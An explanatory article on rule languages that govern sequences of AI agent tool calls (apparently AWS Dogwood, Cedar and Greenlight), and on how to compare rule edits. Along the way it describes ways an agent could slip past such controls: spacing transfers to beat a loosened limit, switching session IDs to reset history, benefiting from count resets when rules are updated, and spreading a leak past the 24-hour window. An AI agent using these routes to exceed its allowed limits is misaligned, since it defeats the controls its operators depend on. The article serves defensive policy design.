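Suppose an editor changes "12 hours" to "1 hour". The two versions give the same answer for any transfer with no earlier ones in the session, so comparing single requests without their history finds no difference. But under the new rule, an agent that waits slightly more than an hour between $50,000 transfers can make 12 of them in 12 hours, for a total of $600,000. The old rule allowed only $50,000 in that time.

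Comparing single requests is therefore not enough once a rule depends on earlier calls. The comparison has to cover sequences:

```
newly allowed sequences = sequences allowed after the change
                          − sequences allowed before it
```

An agent with 20 tools can make about 10 trillion different sequences of ten calls, even ignoring differences in arguments and the time between calls. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar's analysis tools do not support conditions on history, and AWS gives this as its reason for creating Dogwood as a separate language. Rules without such conditions still work in Dogwood, so a team could keep them in a separate set and analyze that set exactly.

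Dogwood's design suggests a partial solution. It evaluates the condition on history first and passes the result to Cedar as part of the request. A solver could treat that result as an unknown value and report how the decision depends on it. However, the solver would have no information about how the old and new conditions are related, so it might include an impossible case in which transfers exceed $50,000 in the past hour but not in the past 12 hours. Margrave had the same problem with ID numbers above 10 and above 20, and someone would again have to supply the missing constraint.

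AWS Greenlight's solver considers every order in which an agent could call its tools and looks for one that breaks a rule, according to the analyst Frank Dickson in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that the service also looks for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action.

This kind of analysis needs a written rule to check against. If the $50,000 limit on transfers in 12 hours were still a requirement, the analysis could show that some sequence exceeds it. It couldn't do so if the editor had changed the only statement of that limit. Dickson also notes that some checks are inconclusive and that the proofs assume tools report their results correctly. An identity check that wrongly returned "verified" would satisfy the bank's rule.

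#### What counts as history

The wording of a Dogwood rule determines which events it counts. In an example that InfoQ takes from AWS, an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment under a $5,000 limit. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero and the rule allows all three. If it adds up requested transfers, the third brings the total to $6,000 and the rule blocks it. A test that made the transfers one after another would not reveal this difference.

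Because the bank's $50,000 rule counts requests, a blocked request for $60,000 still adds to the total, and the agent cannot transfer any money in that session for the next 12 hours.

History also covers only one session, and the program that calls the gateway supplies the session's ID. According to AWS, starting a new session starts a new count. An agent that could choose its own session ID could therefore avoid the $50,000 limit by switching to a new ID. A rule can look back at most 24 hours, so even within one session it cannot stop a leak that takes a week.

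Adding or updating a rule that uses history also resets the count, because the service ends all active sessions that depend on that set of rules. It does this so that no decision mixes history recorded under the old rules with the new ones. But an agent that has already transferred $45,000 then begins its next session with the full $50,000 available, even if the edit didn't involve the transfer limit. The agent also loses any recent approvals and has to request them again. A preview of the rule change should show both effects.

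A team could forbid the agent from contacting anyone outside the company after it reads confidential data, such as the payroll file. InfoQ mentions a rule of this kind. It would stop the agent from reading the file and then emailing it out, although each call might be allowed by itself. It would also stop harmless outside emails later in the session, because the rule depends on what the agent has read, not on what the email contains.

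Until tools can compare two sets of sequence rules directly, a team can replay complete recorded sessions under both versions, keeping the original order and timing of the calls. AWS also lets customers run a new rule in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. Neither method would reveal the $600,000 in transfers unless an agent had already attempted something like it, which is the usual limitation of log replay.
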